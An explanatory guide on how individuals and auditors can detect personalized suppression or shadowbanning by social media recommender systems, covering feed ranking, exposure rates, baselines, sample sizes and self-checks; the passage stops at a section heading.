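# How individuals and auditors can detect personalized suppression by recommender systems

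## What personalized suppression is and who can observe it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts each user of a social media platform sees. Suppression occurs when a restriction on a post's author, content or audience causes the system to show the post to fewer people, or to fewer people in a particular group, than it otherwise would. Suppression is personalized when it depends on the viewer, so that some people see the post and others do not. A shadowban is a restriction on the visibility of an account or post that the platform does not disclose to the author.

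Users have trouble detecting personalized suppression of their posts because it happens in other people's feeds. They can see a post on their own profile, and usually its view count, but they can't see their followers' feeds. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* (Nicholas, 2022) reports a survey in which nearly one in ten US social media users believed that a platform had shadowbanned them. Most of them had no way to check, because a shadowbanned post and an unpopular one look the same to the person who wrote them.

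### How a platform builds a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes part of the code behind its "For You" feed, along with notes that describe the order of the steps (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from strangers. A model retrieves the strangers' posts based on their similarity to things the user has engaged with. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the company's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline to its inputs and put the number of candidates at about 1,700.

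Filters then drop duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts that are too old (more than 48 hours, in the 2025 code). For each post that remains, a model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, block its author and so on. The score is a weighted sum of those probabilities:

score(post, viewer) = Σ weight(action) × P(viewer takes that action on the post)

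Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. The system then adjusts the scores. With the default settings of the 2025 code, for example, a reply from an account the viewer does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score, though X can set other values in production. Finally, the system sorts the posts, keeps the top of the list, and runs a visibility filter that removes content such as spam and gore.

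Instagram works similarly. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* describes how Instagram first collects the available posts and later orders them by how valuable the viewer will probably find them.

A post can drop out at any of these steps, and its absence looks the same to the viewer each time. The retrieval model may never have selected the post, the viewer may have muted a word in it months ago, or it may have scored just below the cutoff. Most posts are missing from most feeds for reasons like these, so a single absence is very weak evidence of suppression.

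### Removal, demotion, exclusion from search and low ranking

Removal takes a post down for everyone, or for everyone in one country, and tends to leave traces. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) describes how researchers collect the notices that platforms put up in place of removed content. The reason a platform gives may be dubious, but there is rarely doubt that it removed the post.

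Demotion lowers a post in the ranking but leaves it online, so there is no notice to collect. Meta says that it removes or demotes content when its systems predict that the content is objectionable under its policies. Platforms can also disclose individual demotions. When the technology news site 404 Media posted an investigation into drug advertisements on Instagram, the platform limited the post's reach within hours and cited its "Recommendation Guidelines". This demotion was not a shadowban because Instagram disclosed the reason.

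Exclusion from search affects people who look for an author, but it can leave followers' feeds unchanged. A post can also be missing from feeds and still appear in search. In September 2023, Fortune described a planned X label for accounts with sensitive media. The label's text warned of possible exclusion from the For You and Following timelines, recommended notifications, trends and search results. A post that appears normally on one of these surfaces may be missing from another.

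Demotion is hard to distinguish from ordinary low ranking because the two look the same from outside. A post has been demoted if the same system would have shown it to more people without the restriction, but outsiders cannot rerun the feed to find out. Engagement figures don't settle the question, because a demoted post has fewer chances to collect likes, and its low engagement then looks like the reason for its low rank. Rogers raises the same difficulty for popular posts, where a researcher cannot easily separate users' interest from the platform's own promotion. Some rules are also borderline, such as the 0.5625 factor above, which lowers every reply from a stranger, whoever wrote it. One could reasonably call that either a design choice or a restriction on a kind of content.

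Restrictions can also apply to an account, a post, or an author-viewer pair. An account-level restriction affects everything an author posts. X's code contains a label named "DoNotAmplify", for instance, but Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release about what triggers it. A post-level restriction affects one post and leaves the author's other posts alone. A pair-level restriction hides an author from one viewer only. Platforms routinely filter this way when a viewer mutes or blocks someone, and a platform could apply the same kind of filter without the viewer requesting it.

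Restrictions by country fall somewhere in between. In August 2026 the Indian fact-checking site Alt News interviewed Shrishti Khanna, a political content creator with 104,000 Instagram followers. Instagram had blocked her account in India the month before, and she said she received no notice. She learned of the block when people in India wrote to say they could not view her account, and she then found the restriction by searching through the settings.

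### The exposure table

Khanna's followers had information that she lacked. A table can show what each party knows. Each row is a post, each column is a user, and each cell is 1 if the platform showed that post to that user and 0 if it did not.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Journalist C | Journalist D | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's post | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Tuesday's post | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

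The row total is the post's reach. Dividing it by the number of eligible viewers gives the exposure rate. An author sees at most the row total, usually as a rough view count. Here the two totals are equal, even though Tuesday's post reached no journalists.

Each viewer sees only their own feed. In practice, they notice only the posts that appear in it, because nobody misses a post they were never shown unless they have a reason to look for its author.

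Only the platform has a complete record of which posts each user was shown. It needs nearly all of that record to run the service. For example, X's list of inputs to its feed includes a compact record of the posts each user has already seen, which the system uses to avoid showing them twice.

Every method of detecting suppression involves finding out whether the platform showed particular posts to particular viewers. A friend who checks their own feed can report whether one post appeared there. Auditors can run sock puppets, which are accounts set up to record what the platform shows to a given kind of user, and volunteers can donate records of what it shows to real users. Legal disclosure could in principle reveal which posts the platform showed to every user. A post's absence from one feed means little by itself, but it starts to count as evidence of suppression if the platform showed that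 post to a comparable viewer, or showed a comparable post to the same viewer.

### A restriction that the view count hides

Suppose an author has 1,000 followers, each with a 30% chance of seeing a given post, and 100 of those followers are journalists. The author can expect 1,000 × 0.3 = 300 views. If the platform hides the post from the journalists, the expected total falls to 900 × 0.3 = 270, a 10% drop. Expected views among the journalists fall from 30 to zero.

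Whether the author would notice a shortfall depends on how much view counts normally vary. If each of the 1,000 followers independently had a 30% chance of seeing a post, view counts would vary around 300 with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 14.5 views. A shortfall of 30 would then be about two standard deviations, enough to make a careful author suspicious.

Real counts vary more, because the topic, the hour and the first few reactions shift everyone's chance at once. Suppose the chance averages 30% but varies from post to post with a standard deviation of five percentage points. That variation alone has a standard deviation of 50 views, which brings the combined standard deviation to about 52. The shortfall of 30 views is then about 0.6 standard deviations, and more than a quarter of unrestricted posts would do as badly or worse. Meta defended itself by pointing to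 this kind of variation when progressive Instagram accounts lost views in 2024. A spokesperson said that other factors might be responsible and that ebbs and flows in reach are common (Fortune, 2024).

Averaging over many posts reduces the noise, but slowly. At that level of scatter, the author would need roughly 22 posts from before the restriction and 22 from after it for the drop to reach two standard errors. The author would then know that views had fallen by a tenth, but not which viewers accounted for the drop.

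Asking the journalists is far more efficient. If each had an independent 30% chance of seeing the post, the probability that ten of them all missed it would be 0.7¹⁰, about 3%, and for twenty it would be 0.08%. These figures also assume independence, and journalists on the same beat may all be busy on the same evening, or may behave so similarly that the ranking model scores the post low for all of them. One post is therefore not really enough, but a few cells from the journalists' columns are more informative here than dozens of row totals.

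### From hidden bans to published demotion policies

Hidden restrictions are older than ranked feeds. Some bulletin boards of the mid-1980s had a setting that let a troublesome user keep posting messages that no other member could see. The word "shadowban" came from web forums in the early 2000s, where moderators made a troll's or spammer's posts invisible to everyone except the author. In the exposure table, such a post is a row with a 1 in the author's column and 0 in every other column. Anyone with a second account could test for this kind of ban.

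As feeds became ranked, users began to call any unannounced loss of visibility "shadowbanning", while platforms kept the older meaning. The two meanings came into conflict in 2018, when Twitter's search bar stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans. Twitter denied shadowbanning, which it defined, according to Fortune, as deliberately making someone's posts undiscoverable to everyone else without the author's knowledge. Anyone who visited these politicians' profiles could still see their posts. Twitter blamed a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of users across the political spectrum.

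According to Nicholas, Twitter also acknowledged in 2018 that it used signals such as who follows an account to judge whether its owner was taking part in healthy conversation, and that it reduced the visibility of content from those who were not. Both statements could be accurate, because the narrow definition excluded demotion. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said more bluntly in 2020 that "Shadowbanning is not a thing."

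Platforms have since moved towards admitting demotion and defending it. After buying Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk promised an update that would tell users whether they had been shadowbanned and why, and the account label that X previewed in 2023 was a step towards that. *Revealing The Secret Power* (Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company's 2024 updates to its terms of service began to acknowledge such practices. At Instagram, Mosseri said in June 2024 that it was not the platform's place "to amplify political news" from accounts a user does not follow. Authors can now read platforms' own statements that demotion happens, but they still cannot tell whether a particular post was demoted unless the platform notifies them.

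### The Indian protest posts of July 2026

The Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) is a satirical Indian movement that began as an Instagram page and has more than 24 million followers there. On 20 July 2026, it led a student protest march in Delhi. *Meta accused of shadow-banning Delhi protest content* (Gupta, 2026) reported that within days, users were complaining that the reach of protest photos and videos had dropped sharply without warning. The Indian digital rights group SFLC.in took the complaints seriously in its *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning of Content*, but conceded that the reasons behind them "remain unclear".

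There were several possible explanations. Government officials confirmed takedown requests for some protest content, according to The Economic Times' *Meta ‘mistakenly’ blocked CJP spokesperson's WhatsApp account amid content-blocking allegations* (2026). The article also reported complaints that Instagram was putting "sensitive content" warnings on harmless television clips. According to people aware of the matter cited in the article, Meta's automated systems had suspended a party spokesperson's WhatsApp account by mistake, without a government directive.

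Instagram withheld the party's own account in India, citing a legal request, and then restored it. Shrivastav (2026) reported in *CJP Founder Abhijeet Dipke Confirms Instagram Account Restored After Brief Legal Restriction* that neither Meta nor the government had explained either step. ThePrint's *Protesters’ torn clothes flagged as ‘sexual content’* describes another case, in which Instagram took down a reel with millions of views under a rule on adult sexual exploitation. A technical fault was also possible. In an earlier controversy over Instagram Stories, a Meta spokesperson told The Markup (2024) that a global bug was to blame and that the company was not intentionally limiting reach. Some of the protest clips may also have had less reach because there were thousands of similar ones.

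The government suspected the opposite bias. The New Indian Express' *Centre turns up heat on Meta* (2026) reported that a minister had asked Meta whether it accepted payments to promote provocative content. According to Iyer's *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (2026), the information technology ministry told Meta in October to ensure that its algorithms did not cause "disproportionate exposure" to a limited set of narratives.

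Later reporting established that government removal orders were one of the causes. Iyer cites nearly 200,000 orders between March and July 2026, and reports that Meta had connected its systems to the government's portal so that requests went through without review by its employees. SFLC.in's own records, which Mehrotra (2026) obtained for *Shrinking reach, silent bans*, show 51 posts taken down in July across Instagram, Facebook and X, and 174 in October on Instagram alone. The July count probably covers a small part of what the orders affected.

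A list of takedowns also can't settle the original complaint, because it leaves out posts that stayed online but lost views. Demotion, a warning screen, a bug or competition from other posts could explain that loss about equally well. Telling these apart requires data from the days in question showing whether viewers in India could open the post, whether it appeared in followers' feeds, and how often the same author's posts on other subjects reached the same people.

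## Choosing what to compare before collecting data

Users who suspect a shadowban tend to look for one of two signs. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite the figures from Nicholas's survey: 44% pointed to a drop in engagement, and 42% had checked their visibility from a second account. These checks answer different questions, and neither shows whether a particular group of readers missed the posts. "I am being suppressed" becomes testable once the author chooses one of these claims:

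- The account carries a restriction, such as a label that keeps it out of search results. The counterfactual is the same account, with the same posts and followers, without the label.
- A post reached fewer people than a comparable post. The counterfactual is the reach the post would have had, on the same day and with the same followers, if the platform had not restricted it.
- The platform withheld a post from a particular group of viewers. The counterfactual is what those viewers would have seen if the platform had ignored their membership of the group and their interests and habits had stayed the same.

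Evidence for one claim about suppression doesn't establish another. For example, a label on an account might only affect a search page that the author's readers never use, and the platform can hide a post from journalists even if the account has no label.

Even a company's own staff can't tell from a view count whether their recommender suppressed a title. In *Beyond Raw Engagement*, Guo, Lee and Tong (2026) note that views and clicks at Netflix reflect a combination of the title's quality, the model's behavior, how the page presents the title and the size of its audience. The researchers try to estimate what the recommender would have done without a given title or model decision. Netflix can study its own system to do this, but outsiders need an observable substitute for the counterfactual.

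### Exposure rates and eligible viewers

The basic measurement is the exposure rate, the number of viewers to whom the platform showed the post divided by the number of eligible viewers.

A viewer is eligible if they could have received the post and were active while it was circulating. Someone who had blocked the author could not have received it. Someone who first opened the For You feed three days after the post went up could not have received it either, given the 48-hour limit in X's 2025 code.

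Suppose 200 journalists and 200 other readers follow an author. Only 100 of the journalists open the app in the relevant period, and 15 of them see the post. Of the other readers, 180 open it and 54 see the post. The exposure rates are 15/100 = 15% and 54/180 = 30%, which gives:

difference = 15% − 30% = −15 percentage points

ratio = 15% ÷ 30% = 0.5

Dividing by all 200 followers in each group would have given 7.5% and 27%, a ratio of about 0.28, and the gap would have looked much larger because the journalists were busy.

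The definition of "eligible" must not exclude viewers because of the restriction being tested. If an author suspects that a platform is hiding a post in India, viewers in India have to stay in the denominator, even though the suspected block would stop them from receiving the post.

The difference gives the practical loss, here 15 of every 100 eligible journalists. The ratio is better for comparing posts with different normal reach, but it jumps around when the counts are small. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X during the US presidential election, deals with this by adding one to both sides. For each author, it compares the average number of appearances per 1,000 posts in the feeds of left-leaning sock puppets with the average in politically balanced ones:

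amplification = ((left-leaning average + 1) ÷ (balanced average + 1) − 1) × 100%

Averages of 3 and 7 would give (4 ÷ 8 − 1) × 100% = −50%. Adding 1 to each average prevents division by zero and pulls differences between rarely seen authors towards zero. The result measures share of the feed, so it doesn't give the proportion of eligible viewers who received any one post.

### What each baseline assumes

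In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that no baseline is neutral, because nobody can say how many people ought to see a given item. They recommend naming the baseline and, preferably, using more than one. They also prefer impressions (the number of times people saw the content) to likes or shares, which reflect users' behavior more.

A randomized twin is the most convincing baseline. The auditor creates two matching accounts or posts and randomly chooses which one gets the suspect feature, such as a political hashtag. With enough pairs, other differences average out. The design assumes that the twins don't affect each other, which is hard to guarantee on a social network. Followers of one twin may share its post with followers of the other, or the platform may treat the second copy as spam.

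To test claims about groups of viewers, auditors compare twin viewing accounts. They usually create a "conservative" sock puppet by having it like conservative posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that this mixes the platform's response to who the user appears to be with its response to what the user does. Auditors can separate the two by giving accounts with different profile signals the same rules of behavior.

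Platforms can randomize far more easily than outsiders can. Some recommenders already choose content partly by chance, and *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) proposes logging content that the system could have shown but did not, along with its odds of being chosen relative to the content shown. Each pair of shown and unshown content then works as a small experiment, but outsiders cannot use this method without the platform's records.

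A matched post or account is easier to find, but the comparison assumes that the two are alike in everything else that affects reach, and matching can only account for measured differences. Ibrahim and Girmay followed 67 political TikTok accounts in April 2026 and found several mismatches between the pro-Palestinian and pro-Israel accounts. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel account. Views grow more slowly than followers, so views per follower made the larger accounts look suppressed. The pro-Palestinian accounts also posted mostly in Arabic, and the researchers' software typically picked up their videos less than an hour after posting, compared with 128 hours for pro-Israel videos.

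Comparing the same account before and after a suspected restriction removes many of these mismatches, but it assumes that the account's reach would otherwise have continued as before. News cycles, holidays and changes to the app all break that assumption. Comparing the change with that of a similar account can help. If an author's exposure rate falls from 30% to 18% while a similar author's falls from 32% to 27%, the estimated effect is −12 − (−5) = −7 percentage points. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes only that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the restriction.

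Facebook's attempt to reduce political content in February 2021 shows why it helps to count other posts as well as the ones that may be suppressed. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026), the volume of political posts fell by about 0.4% to 0.6%, but their share of all posts did not change significantly. Someone counting only political posts would have missed that other posts had probably declined at a similar rate.

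The fourth option is a chronological feed, which lists posts from followed accounts by time. It removes the ranking model but adds its own assumptions. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a followed account's visibility in such a feed as proportional to how much it posts. An author who contributes one of the 200 daily posts available to a reader gets 0.5% of the feed. Posting ten times a day instead would raise that to almost 5%, even if nobody's interest changed.

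A chronological baseline also takes the reader's list of followed accounts as given, although the platform helped shape it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* shows this problem in a simulation of 100 accounts with the same distribution of interests. The ranking favored some accounts for 50 rounds, which gained them followers. When the remaining boost was small, dividing their exposure in the ranked feed by their exposure in a chronological feed gave a figure below 1, so accounts that the ranking still favored appeared to be at a disadvantage.

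Past suppression would distort the result in the opposite direction, because an account the platform had hidden for years would have fewer followers and therefore a lower chronological baseline. The comparison also can't measure lost reach among strangers, whose chronological feeds would not have included the author at all. It suits the narrower question of whether today's ranking shows existing followers fewer of an author's posts than a chronological feed would.

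### Placebo comparisons and a plan fixed in advance

A placebo comparison repeats the test in a setting where the suspected restriction should have no effect. If the same apparent suppression shows up there, the cause is probably something else.

In January 2026, days after a group of mostly American investors took control of TikTok's US business, users found that they could not send the word "Epstein" in direct messages. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reported that some users could send the word and others could not. According to The Express Tribune's *Testing shows TikTok US direct messages block many single-word texts during outage* (2026), the system also blocked the single word "test", a harmless word that served as the placebo, while "Epstein" went through inside a longer sentence. These results made a ban on the name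 much less likely, though they didn't identify the fault.

A placebo is useful only if it has the features that the rival explanation relies on. The Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023) compared the number of posts under hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. General political and pop-culture hashtags had roughly two Instagram posts for each TikTok post. For subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, the ratio exceeded ten to one, and the institute judged suppression a strong possibility.

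The Cato Institute objected that the counts covered each platform's whole lifetime. Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017, so Instagram had collected posts from years when Tibet was more often in the news. Its users were also older. A comparison with pop-culture hashtags can't rule out these explanations. A better placebo would be a subject that had faded from the news at about the same time as Tibet, had an audience of similar age and did not interest Beijing. Cato conceded that these flaws did not prove TikTok innocent.

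Auditors can also check a statistical test for false positives by shuffling the labels on their accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay randomly reassigned their accounts' political labels 3,000 times, so any difference between the political sides was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should find a significant difference in about 5% of such shuffles. Their comparison of accounts did so in 4%, but a test that treated every hourly reading as independent did so in 95%.

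Fixing the analysis in advance also guards against choosing a method for the result it gives. Ibrahim and Girmay tried 24 defensible ways of analyzing their data, and 19 gave a statistically significant difference in reach, though not all in the same direction. An analyst who chose among them after seeing the results could have found suppression of either side. Ibrahim and Girmay had already committed to an account-level comparison, which showed no significant difference.

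An individual can record the planned comparison in a dated note sent to a friend before collecting data. The note should give the claim, the baseline, the posts and viewers to include, the period, the measure and the smallest drop that would matter. It should also cover future posts, because people usually start to investigate after an unusually bad week, and a week chosen for being bad will look worse than the weeks before it even if nothing has changed.

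### How many viewers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to detect a fall in exposure rate from 30% in a comparison group to 15% in the group that may be missing the post. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of detecting a fall of this size if it is real. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two proportions:

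n per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two exposure rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. So:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.15 × 0.85] ÷ 0.15²

n = 7.84 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225 = 117.6

The auditor needs about 118 eligible viewers in each group, or 236 in total. A slightly different approximation in *Statistical primer* gives 121.

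Detecting a smaller effect takes far more viewers, about 1,250 per group for a fall from 30% to 25%. A fall from 4% to 2% is also a halving, but detecting it takes about 1,140 viewers per group because the starting rate is lower. An author whose posts normally reach few of their followers will therefore struggle to prove even a severe restriction from one post.

The formula requires independent viewers, but colleagues in one newsroom are not independent. Naqvi and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ICC measures how alike they are. With 20 journalists per newsroom and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier of 1.95 raises the required sample from 118 to about 230 people per group. Asking the same 118 people about several posts doesn't add independent viewers either.

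A sample large enough to detect a gap may still measure it imprecisely. If the test finds 30% and 15% with 118 viewers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4.5 to 25.5 points. A null result needs the same care, because a test can miss a real effect when the sample is too small (Gan, 2025, *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*). The interval is useful here because it shows which effects can be excluded. Ibrahim and Girmay could exclude only fairly large differences in reach, roughly those in which an account from one side would outperform an account from the other three times out of four.

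### Which method suits which claim

| Claim | Method | Evidence it yields | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account carries a restriction | Account-status page or request for the platform's records | A named label or recorded decision | The label exists but had no effect on reach |
| The account carries a restriction | Searches from other accounts, with similar accounts as controls | Repeated absence where the controls appear | A search fault or delay |
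| A post reached fewer people | View counts of matched posts or accounts | A gap in reach | The audience was less interested |
| A post reached fewer people | Randomized test on the platform | The effect of one rule or ranking change | Spillover between the groups |
| A group did not get the post | Sock puppets that differ in one signal | A gap in exposure rate | Chance differences in what each account saw early on |
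| A group did not get the post | Data donated by real users | A gap in exposure rate among real viewers | The groups have different interests and habits |

Based on the table, direct records of exposure are preferable for any claim about a group. View counts are the obvious starting point for a claim about total reach, but they need a well-matched comparison. An author with a few hours would do best to start with the account-status page and some searches, which take little time and can reveal a named restriction.

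### Why an effect does not establish a motive

In the same week as the "Epstein" messages, TikTok users reported videos with zero views, and many blamed the new owners. Oracle, one of the investors, said a weather-related power cut at one of its data centers had caused widespread technical problems. The Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) reported that the resulting bugs made some creators see zero views even if people had watched. For those videos the counter was wrong, and there may have been no loss of exposure to blame on the owners.

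Even if an audit establishes a fall from 30% to 15% among journalists, several causes could have produced it. An employee might have written a rule against showing them the post. A ranking model might have learned that journalists rarely like this author's work, in which case there may be no restriction. Many hostile users might have reported the author, or a filter might have misclassified a word.

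Access to the code would not necessarily show whether suppression was intentional. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025), in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms*, think a company is unlikely to code misconduct explicitly and that misconduct more probably emerges from the system's operation. Ibrahim and Girmay advise reading an outside audit as a bound on the size of an effect, "not as a verdict on intent". Evidence of motive has to come from elsewhere, such as internal messages, instructions to staff or government orders like the ones in India that Iyer described.

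Intent doesn't establish an effect either. Facebook openly set out to reduce political content in 2021, and the measured change was under 1%.

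## Checks one person can run on their own account

An author can look for a post where it should appear, ask some followers whether they saw it, and run small experiments with new posts. It is best to look first, because asking people about a post prompts them to find it, and their visits can change what the platform shows them afterwards.

### Looking for the post

The author should start by saving the suspect post's web address, exact wording and posting time, along with the same details for an ordinary post of about the same age. The ordinary post serves as a control, so if a check fails for both posts, the likely cause is a fault in the platform or the check. The posting time matters because anyone who looks for the post in X's For You feed after the 48-hour limit probably won't find it. Screenshots need times too, since a platform can lift a restriction before anyone else sees it.

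The next step is to read the platform's own notices. In August 2026, X announced that users could check their posts for restrictions (Hutchinson, 2026, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*). The page, Under the Hood, lists visibility labels, tags that can limit where an account or post appears. *I tried X’s official shadowban checker, “Under the hood”* (Roboin Blog, 2026) describes a developer's report for July, which covered 383 posts. X had labeled two of them as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to non-followers. Because the report covered a past month, it couldn't have explained a drop that began the week the developer checked.

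X has since begun telling users when it reduces their posts' visibility to comply with local laws (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*). Since 30 October it has also identified individual labeled posts. According to *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (popculturenews, 2026), it does so only when fewer than 5% of the account's posts that month received the label. The account must also be at least a year old and have posted ten times in the previous month. Because one labeled post in 20 is exactly 5%, an author needs at least 21 posts in the month before X will identify even one, which excludes many small accounts.

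A label is good evidence of a restriction, but a report with no label is weaker evidence that there is none. The blogger onyxdigital, in *Demoted, but not labelled*, reads X's code as exempting some accounts from a label on low-ranked replies, but not from the low ranking itself. If that is right, those accounts could get a report with no label while X demotes their replies.

Instagram introduced its Account Status page in October 2021. Rekdal's *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?* says the page shows professional accounts whether their content has broken the rules and whether Instagram can recommend it to non-followers. An eligible post can still rank low, and the page doesn't show how many followers received it. LSE's *Instagram’s Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory* describes a survey of 100 pole-dancing creators, many of whom reported that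 the tools offered little transparency or recourse. Instagram had apologized to pole dancers in 2019 for hiding their hashtags, so they had more reason than most users to distrust Instagram.

The author can then open the post's address in a private browser window without logging in. If the post loads, the platform has not removed it for everyone in that country. If a login prompt appears, the check is inconclusive. Platforms change what logged-out visitors can see, so the control post is especially useful here.

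A post can also load even when it is being suppressed. For The Markup's *How We Investigated Shadowbanning on Instagram* (2024), reporters posted ten comments that resembled spam. Instagram hid eight of them from every logged-in account except the commenter's, but the reporters could still read the hidden comments in a logged-out browser.

A better test therefore uses a logged-in account that does not follow the author, shares no contacts with them, and preferably runs on a different device. A friend's account is a poor substitute on some platforms. On Facebook, according to Rekdal, a blocked post can remain visible to the author's direct connections. If the suspected block applies to one country, the test account has to be in that country.

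Two or three such accounts are better than one, because their results may differ. When The Markup created a new hashtag, some of its accounts got an error saying there were no results, while others could browse the hashtag's posts. Opening a profile directly shows only that the post is available there, not whether the platform puts it in anyone's feed.

The author should search from the unconnected account for their exact account name and then for a distinctive phrase from the post. They should note whether the name appears among the suggestions or only in the full results, since Twitter's 2018 fault affected the suggestions but left the profiles open. If the author's name or post is missing but the control appears, they can reasonably suspect a search restriction. Slow indexing could also explain it, and repeating the search a few hours later helps rule that out. Hashtag searches on Instagram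 are harder to interpret because the app removed its "Recent posts" option during 2023, according to The Markup, and the remaining options favor posts that are already popular.

Replies need a separate check because a platform can hide them without hiding the author's own posts. The author replies to someone else's post, then opens the thread from the unconnected account and expands any section of hidden replies. A reply far down the thread may just have ranked low, but a reply that is counted and not shown is stronger evidence of suppression. Under one of The Markup's test posts, Instagram displayed "View 1 comment" to everyone, but other users who opened the comments saw a message that there were none yet.

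Some third-party tools automate these checks, but they tend to break. Nicholas's *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* mentions that shadowban.eu, which tested whether Twitter was hiding a user's replies or leaving their name out of searches, had closed by 2022. The browser extension Shadowban Scanner stopped displaying its messages on X posts after X changed its site, until its developer released a fix, according to Roboin Blog's *Shadowban Scanner has been updated to v4.0.3* (2026). If a tool reports nothing, it may have stopped working.

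In late 2026, the most useful quick checks are the account-status pages and searches from an unconnected account. Logged-out viewing is less reliable. None of these checks shows what followers received in their feeds.

### Asking followers what they saw

Asking followers whether they saw a post works on any platform because it needs no cooperation from the company. The author should number the follower list and pick names at random, including people who have already liked the post. They certainly saw it, so leaving them out would make the post look suppressed. Choosing only loyal fans or only people who rarely open the app would also distort the result.

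The message should go out after the post has finished circulating, which takes about two days on X. It can briefly describe four posts, without links, and ask recipients which ones they remember seeing in their feed. The four are the suspect post, two ordinary posts from the same days, and one post that the author never published. The message should ask recipients to answer from memory and to say whether they opened the app on those days. It should not mention suppression.

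The invented post identifies people who say yes to everything. The ordinary posts show how often followers remember a post that the platform presumably did not restrict, which is the right baseline because people forget much of what they scroll past. Dividing views by followers would give a worse estimate, since view counts can include strangers and repeat views.

Suppose the ordinary posts suggest that each follower has a 30% chance of seeing and remembering a post. If 13 followers are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is:

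(1 − 0.3)¹³ = 0.7¹³ ≈ 0.0097

This is just under 1%, so 13 misses would be surprising for an unrestricted post. An author with lower reach would have to ask many more followers to get below 1%, 44 if the normal chance were 10% and 90 if it were 5%.

The test detects a complete block well but a demotion poorly. If the platform cut each follower's chance of seeing the post from 30% to 15%, all 13 would miss it only about 12% of the time. Usually at least one would see it, and the author could not tell the demotion from an ordinary day of low reach. A single reliable sighting does rule out a block on all followers.

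The figure of 1% also depends on the followers missing the post for unrelated reasons, which is rarely true. A major news story can crowd the post out of everyone's feed, or the post may simply be dull. Suppose one post in ten flops for a reason like this, and each follower's chance of seeing it falls to 5%. To keep the average at 30%, the chance for the other posts must be about 32.8%. The probability that all 13 miss a post is then:

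0.1 × 0.95¹³ + 0.9 × 0.672¹³ ≈ 0.056

That is nearly six times the original figure, even though the average chance has not changed. Choosing followers from different cities and professions helps with causes that affect one community, but not if the post was dull. Repeating the test with another post and new followers is better. If the causes of the two complete misses were unrelated, an unrestricted author would get both only about 0.3% of the time.

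To test whether a platform is hiding a post from one group, the author needs to question followers both inside and outside that group. Suppose none of 13 journalists saw the post, but five of 13 other followers did. If being a journalist made no difference, the chance that all five sightings would be among the other followers is 1,287 ÷ 65,780, or about 2%. Doubling it to allow for a gap in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.04. With four sightings instead of five, the p-value would be about 0.10. The groups might still have different interests, so the ordinary posts should include one on a similar subject.

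Some users already do this informally. University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* reports that people test each other's suspicions and share what they find, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Friends who know about the suspicion are likely to look for the post, which weakens the test.

### Posting matched pairs in random order

If the author suspects that a particular word, link or hashtag is causing the problem, an experiment is better than asking about old posts. The author writes 12 pairs of posts, each pair matched for subject, length and format. One coin toss decides which post in a pair gets the suspected item, and another decides which goes out first. The author publishes the two posts at the same hour on different days and records each one's views after 48 hours.

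A coin toss decides which post gets the hashtag, because an author who expects the hashtag to fail may unconsciously attach it to the weaker post. Another toss decides which version goes first, so that a steady rise or fall in the account's audience does not consistently favor one version. The two texts should differ enough that the platform does not treat the second as a duplicate.

If the hashtag has no effect, it is equally likely that either version will get fewer views. Suppose the version with the hashtag does worse in 10 of the 12 pairs. There are 4,096 possible sequences of results, and 79 of them have the hashtag losing at least 10 times:

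(66 + 12 + 1) ÷ 4,096 ≈ 0.019

Ten losses in 12 pairs give a two-sided p-value of about 0.04. Nine losses would give about 0.15, which is not convincing. Twelve pairs can also miss a real effect. If the hashtag lowered views enough for tagged posts to lose 75% of pairs, the author would see 10 or more losses only about 39% of the time.

A low p-value shows that the hashtag probably reduces views, but it doesn't show that the platform restricts it. A political hashtag might put followers off. Repeating the test with a hashtag that is about as divisive but not suspected of being restricted would help separate these explanations. The test also can't detect a restriction on the whole account, because that would reduce views of both posts in every pair.

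### The Markup's larger version

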